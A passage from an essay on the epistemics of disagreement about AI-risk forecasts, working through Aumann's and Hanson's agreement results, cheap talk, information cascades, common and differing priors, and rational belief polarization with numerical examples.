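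Coming close to agreement needn't take many messages either. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each, however much they know. But near agreement may not last. According to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), lasting agreement can in the worst case take exponentially more communication than describing the evidence, and agreement becomes less reliable as the information is split among more people. Real people also can't do the calculations. Aaronson's procedure for imitating two ideal Bayesians takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, and he calls it impractical. It is therefore sensible for Anne to show Bob her evidence as well as state her credence.

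### Foreseeing a disagreement in public

Aaronson gives an example of how far a rational speaker should expect her opinion to move a listener. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will arrive by 2050. Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they have a common prior, she should expect him to go up to 90% on average, rather than to the 10% or 15% she might expect out of respect for her.

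When Anne and Bob have different priors, she expects shared evidence to close only part of the gap between them, but with a common prior she expects her announcement to close the whole gap. The test example shows why. Before Anne speaks, she thinks there is a 64% chance that Bob's test favoured H.

| | Bob's credence if his test favoured H (64%) | If it went against H (36%) | What Anne expects on average |
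| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before she announces 84% | 70% | 30% | 56% |
| After she announces 84% | 93% | 70% | 84% |

After the announcement, Bob has all of Anne's evidence as well as his own. Anne doesn't know which way Bob's own evidence will push him, but she already allowed for both possibilities when she arrived at 84%.

Hanson's theorem generalises this to the gap between Anne's current estimate and the estimate she expects Bob to have at some later time. If they have a common prior, she cannot reliably tell Bob which direction the gap will be in. Hanson's proof averages over the states consistent with what is common knowledge. Across those states, Anne's estimates and her expectations of Bob's estimates have the same average, so the gap averages zero. If it is also common knowledge that Anne never expects Bob's estimate to be higher than hers, she can never expect it to be lower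 either, because there would be no higher cases to offset the lower ones.

The result is about foreseeing a disagreement publicly. Before Anne has said anything, she can expect Bob to be at 56%, 28 points below her, and she can write this in her diary. But she can't tell Bob, "I expect you to end up less confident than I am," and be right to expect it. She would have reason to say that only if both her tests had favoured H. Bob would realise this and raise his credence, so her prediction would no longer hold. If Bob had only an even chance of hearing her, she could still expect a gap, but half as large.

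Unlike the agreement theorems, Hanson's result doesn't require a conversation to finish, and it holds even if either person receives new private information in the meantime. It therefore applies directly to a forecast with a deadline. Suppose Anne is at 84% and tells Bob that there is a 90% chance he will still be below 50% at the deadline. Even if he reached 100% in every other case, she would expect his forecast to average no more than 55%. With a common prior and mutual trust, she cannot coherently make this announcement and expect him to hear it. Someone who keeps privileged foresight to themselves can be consistent, but the people Cowen was arguing with had told him what they thought.

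Human disagreements hardly ever follow this pattern. As Aaronson (2015) points out, if a friend gives a liberal opinion and hears a more conservative reply, the friend's next opinion will probably still be more liberal than the reply. If the two were ideal Bayesians with a common prior, nobody could predict which side of the reply it would fall on. So at least one of the assumptions usually fails. Aumann thought that the theorem might count against the common prior, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily, but he also noted that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Anne can give either explanation, but she would then be attributing the disagreement to her prior or to Bob's mistakes rather than to what she knows.

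### What stops information from spreading

To rely on private information alone, Anne has to identify something that will keep it from reaching Bob.

A confidentiality agreement may forbid Anne to describe her tests, but it will rarely forbid her to say that she is worried, and Bob can learn from that if he knows where she works. Secrecy can stop her evidence from influencing him only if she also hides her opinion or he doesn't know that she has inside knowledge. Outside evaluators with employee-like access to a company, as in Amodei's plan, would make it harder for secrecy to have this effect, because they could report a credence without publishing the company's secrets.

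Bob may also be unable to check what Anne tells him. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which a speaker can say anything with models, introduced by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which she can withhold evidence but not fake it. If Anne wants to persuade Bob and can prove what she has seen, she will show him whatever helps her case, so he can take her silence as a sign that she has little to show. If she says that her best evidence is secret, he can't tell her apart from a forecaster who has no such evidence unless he can confirm that somebody has forbidden her to speak.

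Some knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced tester may sense that a system is behaving oddly before she can explain why, as a doctor may see that a patient is ill before making a diagnosis. She can still state her credence, but Bob needs to know how often her hunches are right to tell how far to move his own. Aumann describes a similar difficulty with a coin of unknown bias. A person who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so does a person who has seen three heads in four tosses. Someone who hears only "two thirds" doesn't know how much evidence is behind it. Two people may therefore still disagree after one exchange, though more rounds of conversation would eventually bring agreement.

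The most thoroughly studied obstacle is a speaker with an interest in being believed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on her message but wants something somewhat different. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending a false message carries no penalty. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth.

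In a simple case of the model, the credence that Anne's evidence supports is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Bob wants his own credence to match it. Anne wants his to be 10 points higher, perhaps because she thinks he does too little about any given level of risk. She can't just add 10 points to her report, because Bob would expect that and subtract them, and she would then have to add 20. The most she can credibly tell him is whether her number is above or below 30%. If she says "low", he settles at 15%, the middle of the lower range, and if she says "high", he settles at 65%. When her number is exactly 30%, she would like him to be at 40%, halfway between the two. She therefore prefers to say "low" when her number is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so he can believe her.

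| How much higher Anne wants Bob's credence to be | Number of different reports he can believe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (he learns nothing) |

If Anne's evidence supports 90% and she wants Bob's estimate to be 10 points higher than her evidence supports, Bob stops at 65% and she can't talk him any higher, even though both are rational and have a common prior. Anne can foresee this. She is stuck only as long as Bob has nothing but her word to go on. If she can show him the test results, what she wants him to believe no longer matters.

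### Information cascades

Even without secrets or conflicting interests, information can get lost when people see what others decide but not why. Economists call it an information cascade when a person does best to follow earlier decisions whatever his own evidence indicates. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everybody thinks at first that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people then receive private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner sees this choice, which cancels out her own signal, so she goes to A because of the 51%. She would have chosen A whichever signal she had, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, and all 100 end up at A.

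Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out the probabilities in a similar model. Suppose H is true, everyone starts at 50%, and each person has one private signal that is right 70% of the time. People take turns saying only whether H is more likely to be true or false, and anyone at exactly 50% tosses a coin to decide which to say.

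The first person gets a misleading signal and rejects H, and the second also rejects it. Bob speaks third, and his own signal correctly favours H. He knows that the first person's signal went against H. The second person's probably did too, although that person may have had a favourable signal, which would have left them at 50%, and tossed a coin. The two rejections lower Bob's probability for H to 25%, and his own signal raises it to only 43%, so he rejects H. He would have done the same with an unfavourable signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from him, faces the same choice and also rejects H, as does everyone after that.

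When each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the group makes this kind of mistake about 25% of the time, according to the formula that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch derived. One person relying on one signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so the group does only slightly better, even if thousands of people have signals that would settle the question if they pooled them.

A cascade therefore gives Anne a good reason to expect a large majority to reject a true forecast, but a poor reason to expect them to keep rejecting it as public evidence mounts. The thousandth person's opinion rests on the same two rejections as Bob's, so even weak evidence could change it, such as a safety evaluator's published result in favour of H that is no more reliable than a single private signal.

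| | The next person's signal favours H | It goes against H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more rejections | 43%, rejects H | 12%, rejects H |
| The same, plus one public result for H | 64%, accepts H | 25%, rejects H |

People's own signals matter again, and since H is true, most of them are favourable. With these numbers, a public result that was right only 57% of the time would be enough to break the cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated that in a sequence of 1,000 people whose own signals are right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% with no public signals, 86% with one on average, and 98% with ten. Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade, and people have good reason to suspect this when a technology is developing quickly.

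Real delays can still be long. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch cite a study of Iowa farmers between 1928 and 1941, who took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing about it. They think the farmers were probably in a cascade until more evidence arrived, though caution or cost could produce the same delay. They also distinguish cascades from conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent. This kind of conformity gets stronger as more people join in. If Anne expects the majority to hold out against repeated public evidence, she needs something like that punishment to explain it, because the evidence would have broken a cascade.

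Cascades also depend on people giving crude answers. Suppose the second person's signal had favoured H, and they rejected H on a coin toss. If everyone had stated a credence, the first would have said 30% and the second 50%, and Bob would have reached 70%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, explains that cascades don't form when people's actions always respond at least slightly to their private signals.

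Offering only a few more answers has mixed effects. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives an example in which people have private signals that are right 70% of the time. They choose a number as close as possible to the truth, which is either 0 or 1, and large errors are penalized disproportionately more than small ones. If the possible answers are 0, one half and 1, the first person chooses one half whatever the signal was, because it is safer, and everyone else follows, so nobody's evidence is revealed. With five possible answers, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. A public that mostly answers "not sure" about H may therefore have a good deal of unshared evidence, and asking people for probabilities would reveal some of it.

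Private information can explain why Anne and Bob disagree today, but it can explain why they will still disagree at the deadline only if Anne can say what keeps the information from Bob and give a reason to expect that obstacle to last. Many people who worry about AI cannot offer this explanation, because they argue from published research and public events that Bob can look up himself.

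## What it takes to justify a different starting point

Anne and Bob can disagree without either having private information if they started from different priors, and a low enough prior would keep Bob doubtful until the deadline. But the difference in priors would not explain why Anne should trust her own more than his, and her forecast depends on that.

A "prior" here means the credence someone had before seeing any of the evidence, not just before the next piece of news. Anne's current credence reflects everything she has learned, so part of her disagreement with Bob may come from a difference in information. Suppose she is at 80% and he is at 10%, and their only evidence is some published research that both consider nine times as probable if H is true as if it is false. Dividing their odds by nine gives priors of about 31% for Anne and 1% for Bob. No evidence accounts for the gap between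 those priors, so Anne has to defend it in some other way.

### The dispute over common priors

Most economic models of people with different information give them a common prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asked why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Savage thought that two reasonable people could see the same evidence and have different degrees of confidence. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) points out that even Aumann, who generally supports the assumption, granted that it does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach.

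The case for common priors starts from the idea that beliefs should differ only when information does. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue that if two jurors know the same things about a crime, it would be disturbing if their honest opinions depended on personal traits that have nothing to do with it. Cowen and Hanson also point out that almost any belief is rational if any prior is. Most people think it is irrational to change your mind from one minute to the next without learning anything. They therefore already require a person's earlier and later selves to share a prior, and they need a reason not to require the same of different people.

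Morris's best-known argument against assuming a common prior is that it would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that this argument needs extra premises. Aumann's theorem also requires it to be common knowledge which prior people share, that they follow Bayes' rule, that they learn only truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Weakening any one of these conditions lets people with a common prior go on disagreeing. For example, Anne and Bob might share a prior but each suspect the other of using a different one. Lasting disagreement is therefore poor evidence that priors differ.

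### One rational response or several

Philosophers discuss almost the same question when they ask whether a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to a statement (Uniqueness) or sometimes more than one (Permissivism).

According to *Permissivism* (Smith, 2023), the most developed case for permissivism is that people can approach evidence in different but equally good ways. William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, and that pursuing one can hinder the other. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors may suspend judgment where someone else would believe. Other permissivists appeal to differences in priors or in standards of evidence. Smith also describes the worry that uniqueness is too demanding, since it is hard to believe that only one credence is rational for the claim that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035.

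Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness by arguing that people use the word "rational" to decide whose opinions to adopt and to plan what to believe in situations they might face. If Anne calls a doctor's diagnosis rational, she is normally ready to accept it without seeing the test results. She would have less reason to accept it if the same results could rationally support the opposite diagnosis.

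The argument about exactness is convincing for a forecast as complicated as H, but it justifies only small differences in credence. Someone can doubt that 37% is the only rational credence without accepting that 10% and 80% are both rational.

If uniqueness is true and Anne and Bob have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it, and Anne needs a reason to think that Bob did. If permissivism is true, both may be rational, but she still needs a reason to think that her approach gets closer to the truth about H. The main argument for permissivism makes such a reason harder to find, because it rests on the premise that the different approaches are equally good.

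Anne can't get the reason from her own prior. Suppose she and Bob score forecasts by the square of the distance from the truth, so that lower is better. By Anne's probabilities, her 80% has an expected score of 0.16 and Bob's 10% has one of 0.65. By Bob's probabilities, his forecast has an expected score of 0.09 and hers has one of 0.58. Each expects to score better than the other, as any two Bayesians with different forecasts would.

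### Hanson's argument from origins

Anne could instead ask where her prior came from. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (Hanson, 2018) gives the example of a person who learns that a brain probe has just altered her prior at random. That person would presumably want her old prior back, so some origins give people a reason to abandon a prior.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) makes this idea precise. Ordinary Bayesian models can't represent it, because everyone in them is certain what everyone's prior is. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which Anne doesn't yet know which priors she and Bob will have. Her pre-prior is her probability distribution, at that stage, over every combination of how the world might be and which priors they might get. It therefore includes her beliefs about how priors arise from genes, upbringing or anything else. Anne and Bob may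 have different pre-priors.

Hanson then imposes one condition, which he calls pre-rationality. Anne's prior must be what she would get by starting from her pre-prior and learning who received which prior:

Anne's pre-prior probability of H, given her prior and Bob's = Anne's prior probability of H

Bob's prior appears on the left side of this equation but doesn't affect the right, so once Anne takes her own prior into account, Bob's must give her no further information about H. Her own prior does affect the right side, so she must believe that she would have had a different prior about H only in situations where H was more or less likely. She therefore has to think that the process that produced her prior made it correlated with the truth, and that Bob's prior is correlated with the truth only as far as it varies with hers.

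Suppose a fair coin decided which of them would start at 80% and which at 10%. It landed heads, and Anne got the 80%. To satisfy the condition, her pre-prior must give H an 80% chance if the coin lands heads and a 10% chance if it lands tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, her pre-prior gives H a 45% chance overall. What she must believe about the coin then follows from Bayes' rule.

| | Chance of heads if H is true | Chance of heads if H is false |
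| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| What Anne must believe to keep her 80% | 89% | 18% |
| What Bob must believe to keep his 10% | 11% | 82% |

Nobody has grounds to believe either of the last two rows. If the coin had nothing to do with H, Anne's prior should have been the same after heads as after tails, and therefore equal to Bob's. This argument uses only Anne's beliefs about the coin, and it works even if Bob has a different pre-prior. It doesn't determine what their shared prior should be, though 45% is a natural choice.

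Hanson thinks that real priors often resemble this case. Even if genes make some people more pessimistic than others, siblings have the same chance of inheriting those genes, and that chance is no higher in a world where pessimism is accurate. Humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment, so the average human attitude could carry some information about the world. But that wouldn't help Anne justify having a different prior from Bob, because they are both human.

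### Priors from different training

Training is a more promising source of a different starting point than a coin. Lederman suggests that scientists with a similar education may finish with the same prior, meaning they are disposed to revise their beliefs in the same way. Different educations could then leave people with different priors. Suppose Anne trained as a safety engineer and Bob as a historian of technology. Her teachers focused on systems that failed, and his on inventions that people feared and then got used to. They have since told each other all the facts they learned, but Anne still takes warning signs more seriously than Bob does.

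If Anne became an engineer because an engineering school happened to offer her a scholarship, her choice of career is like the coin toss. But her training may be tied to the truth, since a profession that drops methods when they give wrong answers would teach other methods if the world were different.

How far Anne's training justifies a different starting point depends on how strongly it is tied to the truth. Suppose she would be at 45% if she ignored both her training and Bob's. She thinks that training like hers is one and a half times as likely to bring someone to 80% on a true claim as on a false one. That justifies a credence of about 55%. To justify 80%, it would have to be almost five times as likely.

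She also has to consider Bob's training. If she thinks that his training is one and a half times as likely to bring someone to 10% when a claim is false as when it is true, and that the two kinds of training err independently, the effects cancel and she is back at 45%. Anne therefore has to explain why Bob's profession is worse at recognising safety, not just say that hers is good at spotting danger.

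### Objections to pre-rationality

Not everyone accepts Hanson's condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online discussion of his paper, describes an example from Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as good evidence about other coins, which is absurd. Yet it can keep its prior without breaking any law of probability. Dai also complained that Hanson doesn't explain how someone who isn't pre-rational could become so. Hanson answered that a complete recipe for becoming rational is too much to ask, and that he was proposing one more constraint on rationality.

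Unlike Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that finding some bias in the process that produced your prior is not enough to make you give it up, because nobody can justify a belief through an endless chain of unbiased steps. But Hanson doesn't demand an endless chain. A prior set by a coin toss has a specific, known fault, and someone who learns that a thermometer shows a random number doesn't need a theory of all measurement to stop relying on it. The robot example does show that Anne could violate pre-rationality and still be coherent in the weakest sense, but she would have no justification for her prior.

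### Whether people disagree honestly

Cowen accused people worried about AI of claiming oracle-like status. Two decades earlier, he and Hanson had made a similar charge against almost everyone. They called a disagreement dishonest if the people disagreeing didn't meet the standards they applied to others. Cowen and Hanson did not try to settle which priors are rational.

People argue about far more subjects than DNA could encode opinions on, so inherited opinions can't explain most disagreements. But people could easily be born with one general belief, that they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as a passing mood or the way somebody first framed a question, would then push a person towards an opinion, and her belief that she reasons better would stop her from changing it when others disagree. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they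 were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

Suppose Anne believes, without evidence, that she reasons better than Bob. She also accepts that if she had been Bob, she would have believed the opposite. Her opinion of their abilities then depends on which of them she is, although that has no bearing on who is right about H. Cowen and Hanson argue that people disapprove of such beliefs in others, as when they complain about a manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified subordinates. Since people still favour themselves in this way, Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, although self-deception usually hides this from the people who disagree.

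Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions are. If one in ten thousand of two billion people met the standard, and everyone had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have stopped having disagreements of this kind. They know of no such pairs, except perhaps in some cult-like or fan-like relationships. This is weak evidence, since a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss. They may also misread everyday criticism. Someone who complains about the manager may only mean that he has ignored the evidence of his subordinates' qualifications, which is a mistake whatever his prior.

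A permissivist can reply more directly that the same evidence can rationally support different credences for different people, so Anne can stay at 80% and still regard Bob as her equal in reasoning. Smith notes that most permissivists who defend different approaches to evidence think each person has only one rational approach. On that view, Anne could not simply choose to adopt Bob's.

This reply answers the charge that Anne is dishonest, but it weakens her claim to foresight. If Bob's approach is as good as hers, she can't say that he is missing something, and she has no independent reason to expect her forecast to be the correct one. If chance gave her one approach and Bob the other, she also faces Hanson's argument about the coin. Permissivism therefore explains why Bob will keep doubting H better than it explains why he is wrong to doubt it.

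### Limited computing power

Anne could also say that real people can't do the calculations an ideal Bayesian would. H depends on long arguments, and two people who have read the same papers may work through those arguments differently. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, gives the example of people who study the same photographs of a jar of jelly beans and estimate the number of beans differently.

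*For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers two people with a common prior who try to reason as Bayesians but make errors. They agree that their estimates pass some simple consistency checks. Hanson proved that they can knowingly disagree about anything only if they also knowingly disagree about an average error. In his thesis version, each has already corrected for any overall bias she can detect, so she expects her estimates to be right on average. If Anne knows that Bob's estimate is lower than hers, and that he knows it too, she has to conclude that his estimates in such situations are too low on average.

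An average over all possible situations is the same whichever situation is the real one. Anne and Bob must therefore disagree about the average because they calculate it differently, not because either has private information about the world.

So even if Anne admits that nobody is an ideal reasoner, she still has to judge who reasons better. She is back to claiming that Bob's thinking is biased and hers is not, which is the claim Cowen and Hanson distrust, and she would need to support it. She might have spent years checking the arguments while Bob spent an afternoon on them, which would be a good reason to expect smaller errors from her. But if Bob knows how much time each of them has spent, he also has a good reason to move towards her view. Hanson leaves open whether it can ever be rational to disagree purely about a calculation.

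### What Anne must be able to say

Anne needs to explain her prior without assuming H. She has to identify something that would have left her less worried if H had been less likely, and explain why it had less of this effect on Bob.

"I have always been a worrier" does not justify her different starting point, because she would have been a worrier whether or not her forecast was right. "I grew up among people who took this seriously" does not justify it either, unless those people had some way of finding out when they were wrong. "My profession abandoned the methods that kept missing failures, and Bob's never had to" is the right kind of reason, but she would need evidence that it is true and that the difference is large enough to support 80%.

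Anne can also give Bob an answer of that kind. If he believes it, he has a reason to adopt her way of weighing the evidence, and much of the gap between them should close. Privileged foresight therefore requires both a good account of her prior and a reason to expect that Bob will not believe it or will never hear it.

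## When the same evidence is read in opposite ways or not trusted

So far, Bob has read any evidence he saw as Anne did. A warning sign raised his credence in H, though the size of the increase could vary. Anne should normally expect Bob's credence to converge with hers, but if he reads the evidence differently, it may not, and each new event can move them further apart.

### A contained accident

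Suppose an AI system does something dangerous that its developer didn't intend, and the developer stops it before anyone gets hurt. Anne thinks this is three times as probable if H is true as if it is false, because systems that people can control would seldom have such accidents. Bob accepts the same facts but gives more weight to the safeguards having worked. He thinks that if AI were as dangerous as H implies, accidents would often cause harm before anyone could stop them, so he counts this one as evidence against H, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6.

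Suppose there are three such accidents, each independent of the others given the truth about H. Anne starts at 50%, and her odds grow by a factor of 27, which takes her to about 96%. Bob starts at 10%, and multiplying his odds by 0.6 three times takes him to about 2%. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to 94, even though both have followed Bayes' rule.

How Anne and Bob read the accidents affects their forecasts more than where they started. Someone who started at 10% but read the accidents as Anne does would now be at 75%, and someone who started at 50% but read them as Bob does would be at 18%.

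What Anne can predict about Bob depends on what else could have happened. The table gives each person's probabilities for a single year.

| | Anne, if H is true | Anne, if H is false | Bob, if H is true | Bob, if H is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contained accident | 60% | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Uncontained accident | 20% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| No accident | 20% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Bob's credence in H falls from 10% to about 6% after a year with a contained accident, and to about 7% after a year with no accident. By the martingale property, he can't expect his credence to fall on average, so some other outcome must be able to raise it a lot. In this example, an uncontained accident would convince him completely, though he gives it less than a 4% chance of happening this year. So Anne can't say that Bob is rational and will count every possible event against H. If he follows Bayes'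 rule, she should be able to name something that would persuade him.

If Anne's credence in H is 50%, she gives a 90% chance that the year's news will make Bob more doubtful and a 10% chance that there will be an uncontained accident. If such an accident would itself be the catastrophe, it would persuade Bob only after the deadline, and everything he could see before then would lower his credence. Anne could then coherently hold all four claims of privileged foresight, including that evidence for H will mount. She could also answer Cowen's question of why twenty more years of evidence would leave people unmoved, at least those who read it as Bob does.

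### Where opposite readings come from

A person's likelihood ratio usually depends on their beliefs about something other than H. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white.

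Jern and colleagues represent such cases with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. They assume that H has only two possible answers, and that two people agree on the arrows and the probabilities attached to them but may differ in their priors about the facts where the arrows begin. If every path from those facts to the evidence runs through H, both people's beliefs about H must move in the same direction. If some path avoids H, their beliefs can rationally move in opposite directions.

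For Anne and Bob, the extra fact might be whether safeguards that catch small accidents would also catch large ones. Bob thinks they would, so each success reassures him. Anne thinks they wouldn't, so she pays attention only to how often the systems misbehave.

Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Psychologists have often called this irrational. But suppose a supporter gives deterrence an 80% chance of being real and only a 20% chance that most experts agree, while an opponent has the opposite numbers. Both believe that studies are right 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right, and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

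Two studies then conflict half the time if the consensus is wrong, but only 18% of the time if it is right. A conflict therefore suggests the experts are wrong. Because each reader already thought the experts were on the other side, the supporter should rise from 80% to about 88%, and the opponent fall from 20% to about 12%.

A 1991 experiment by Plous is closer to Anne and Bob's accident. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns are inevitable and containing them is what matters, while opponents may have thought a safe plant wouldn't break down. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants thought this, only that the experiment can't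 rule it out.

The main weakness of this approach is that a theorist with enough freedom to choose background beliefs can make almost any reaction look rational. One way Jern and colleagues tried to limit that freedom was to simulate networks that allow beliefs to move in opposite directions, with probabilities drawn at random. Two people diverged in between 5% and 12% of trials, which makes rational divergence fairly common but far from the usual result.

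They also ran an experiment in which 417 people had to diagnose a patient from two contradictory test results. In one condition, given the background information, people should have become more confident in the first diagnosis under Bayes' rule. When the experimenters pointed out that both tests couldn't be right, 43% of people in that condition became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. People seem to take background beliefs into account, but Anne shouldn't assume that Bob's reaction is rational just because some set of beliefs would make it rational.

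### Whether more evidence would settle what the evidence means

Anne and Bob may go on disagreeing about what accidents show however much experience they have, even when both are almost sure what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*.

In a simple version of their model, reports on AI systems keep arriving, and each is either alarming or reassuring. Anne thinks about 70% will be alarming if H is true and about 30% if H is false. Bob's figures are 75% and 25%. Both allow a margin of one percentage point either side of their figures, and a 1% chance that the reports have nothing to do with H, in which case any frequency of alarming reports is equally likely.

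Over the long run, 70% of the reports turn out to be alarming. Anne expected this figure if H was true, so her probability of H rises from 50% to more than 99.9%. Bob expected a different figure whether H was true or false. After enough reports he can't attribute the difference to chance, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and stays at 10%. If the figure had been 75%, Bob would have become almost certain of H and Anne would have stayed at 50%. Both can foresee this, and each is about 99% sure of learning the truth while expecting the other to fail.

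Acemoglu and colleagues show that this result is general. Whenever two people are certain what the evidence means, one can add a tiny amount of uncertainty that leaves both almost sure they will disagree forever. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that opinions merge, because that theorem is about predictions of future data. Anne and Bob come to agree that 70% of future reports will be alarming, but they disagree about what that implies about H.

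The result relies on the assumption that neither hypothesis rules out any frequency of reports, so a person could take more of the same evidence as a reason to believe H less. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks like proof. If the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments. Someone who hears that every new AI model has failed a safety test might similarly begin to doubt the tests.

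The theorem shows that small uncertainty can prevent agreement, but it often won't. The outcome depends on how quickly each person's probabilities fall for frequencies far from the one they expect. The two people still end up close together if these probabilities fall as fast as in a bell curve, but some disagreement, though perhaps small, remains if they fall slowly. In one such case that Acemoglu and colleagues work out, two people who start at 50% would finish only about one point apart if they expected frequencies of 70% and 75%, and about 26 points apart if they expected 60% and 90%.

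A more serious limitation for a forecast with a deadline is that disagreement can take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is small, the two people will agree closely for a long time before they disagree. Early on, they learn only roughly how often alarming reports occur, and they interpret that in nearly the same way. It takes a huge number of reports to reveal the fine differences in frequency that divide them. So small doubts about what the evidence means are a poor reason to expect Bob to disagree in 2030. Anne needs a large difference in how they read it, like the one between 3 and 0.6.

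### Polarization that people can foresee

In the models so far, neither Anne nor Bob can predict which way their own credence will move. Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that real people often can. A student who leaves for a liberal university in a liberal city can expect to become more liberal, and a friend who stays in a conservative town can expect to become more conservative. Standard Bayesian models rule this out because it violates the martingale property.

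Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, makes the objection precise with the example of Nathan, a student who is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who get involved in politics end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40% chance of becoming a Republican who is at least 70% sure that both are true, and at least a 40% chance of becoming a Democrat who is at least 70% sure that both are false. He should then expect his confidence that the claims are either both true or both false to rise from 50% to at least 56%.

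Dorst's explanation is that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can be unsure how to respond to it. His example is a string of letters with blanks, where you try to tell whether any English word fits. If you find one, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so it is hard to know how much your failure should count. Suppose you start at 50% and have a one in four chance of finding a word. A standard Bayesian who doesn't find one would drop to 33%, so that their average estimate across the two outcomes stays at 50%. Dorst thinks it can be rational to stay nearer to 50%. If you dropped only to 47%, your average would be 60%.

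You could then predict that, after many puzzles, you will be confident that most of them have solutions, although you aren't now. Dorst still requires a rational person to expect each step to make her more accurate. He proves that, under this requirement, foreseeable polarization can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous.

Arguments about H could work the same way. A flaw in an argument is like a word that fits: it is easy to recognise once found, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Dorst told MIT News that people move in opposite directions because they look for flaws in different places. If Anne mostly checks the arguments against H and Bob mostly checks the arguments for it, both will find real mistakes, and Anne will become more confident in H while Bob becomes less so.

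A standard Bayesian would reply that if you can foresee which way your opinion will move, you should correct for it now. This requirement follows from the martingale property, which Anne has to give up for everyone, including herself, if she accepts Dorst's result. She could then say that Bob's growing doubt is both predictable and rational. But if she could have predicted ten years ago that spending time with worried people would make her worried, her own belief is predictable and rational in the same way, and the theory doesn't support either view over the other.

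### Distrust

Bob learns about most AI research and accidents from other people, and he may doubt what they tell him. Suppose he gives H a 5% probability, and a source he thinks has a 50% chance of being reliable tells him that H is true. A reliable source would assert H only if it were true, while an unreliable one would assert it half the time, whether or not it were true.

If H is true, the chance that the source asserts it is 50% + 25%, or 75%. If H is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, so the chance is 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises Bob's credence in H from 5% to about 14%. The assertion also lowers his credence that the source is reliable from 50% to about 9%, because he gave the assertion a 27.5% chance overall and only 2.5 points of that came from a reliable source telling the truth.

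The result is different for people who found H more plausible to begin with.

| Credence in H before | Credence in H after | Source's reliability before | Source's reliability after | Likelihood ratio of the source's next claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | 50% | 9% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| 80% | 92% | 50% | 62% | 4.2 |

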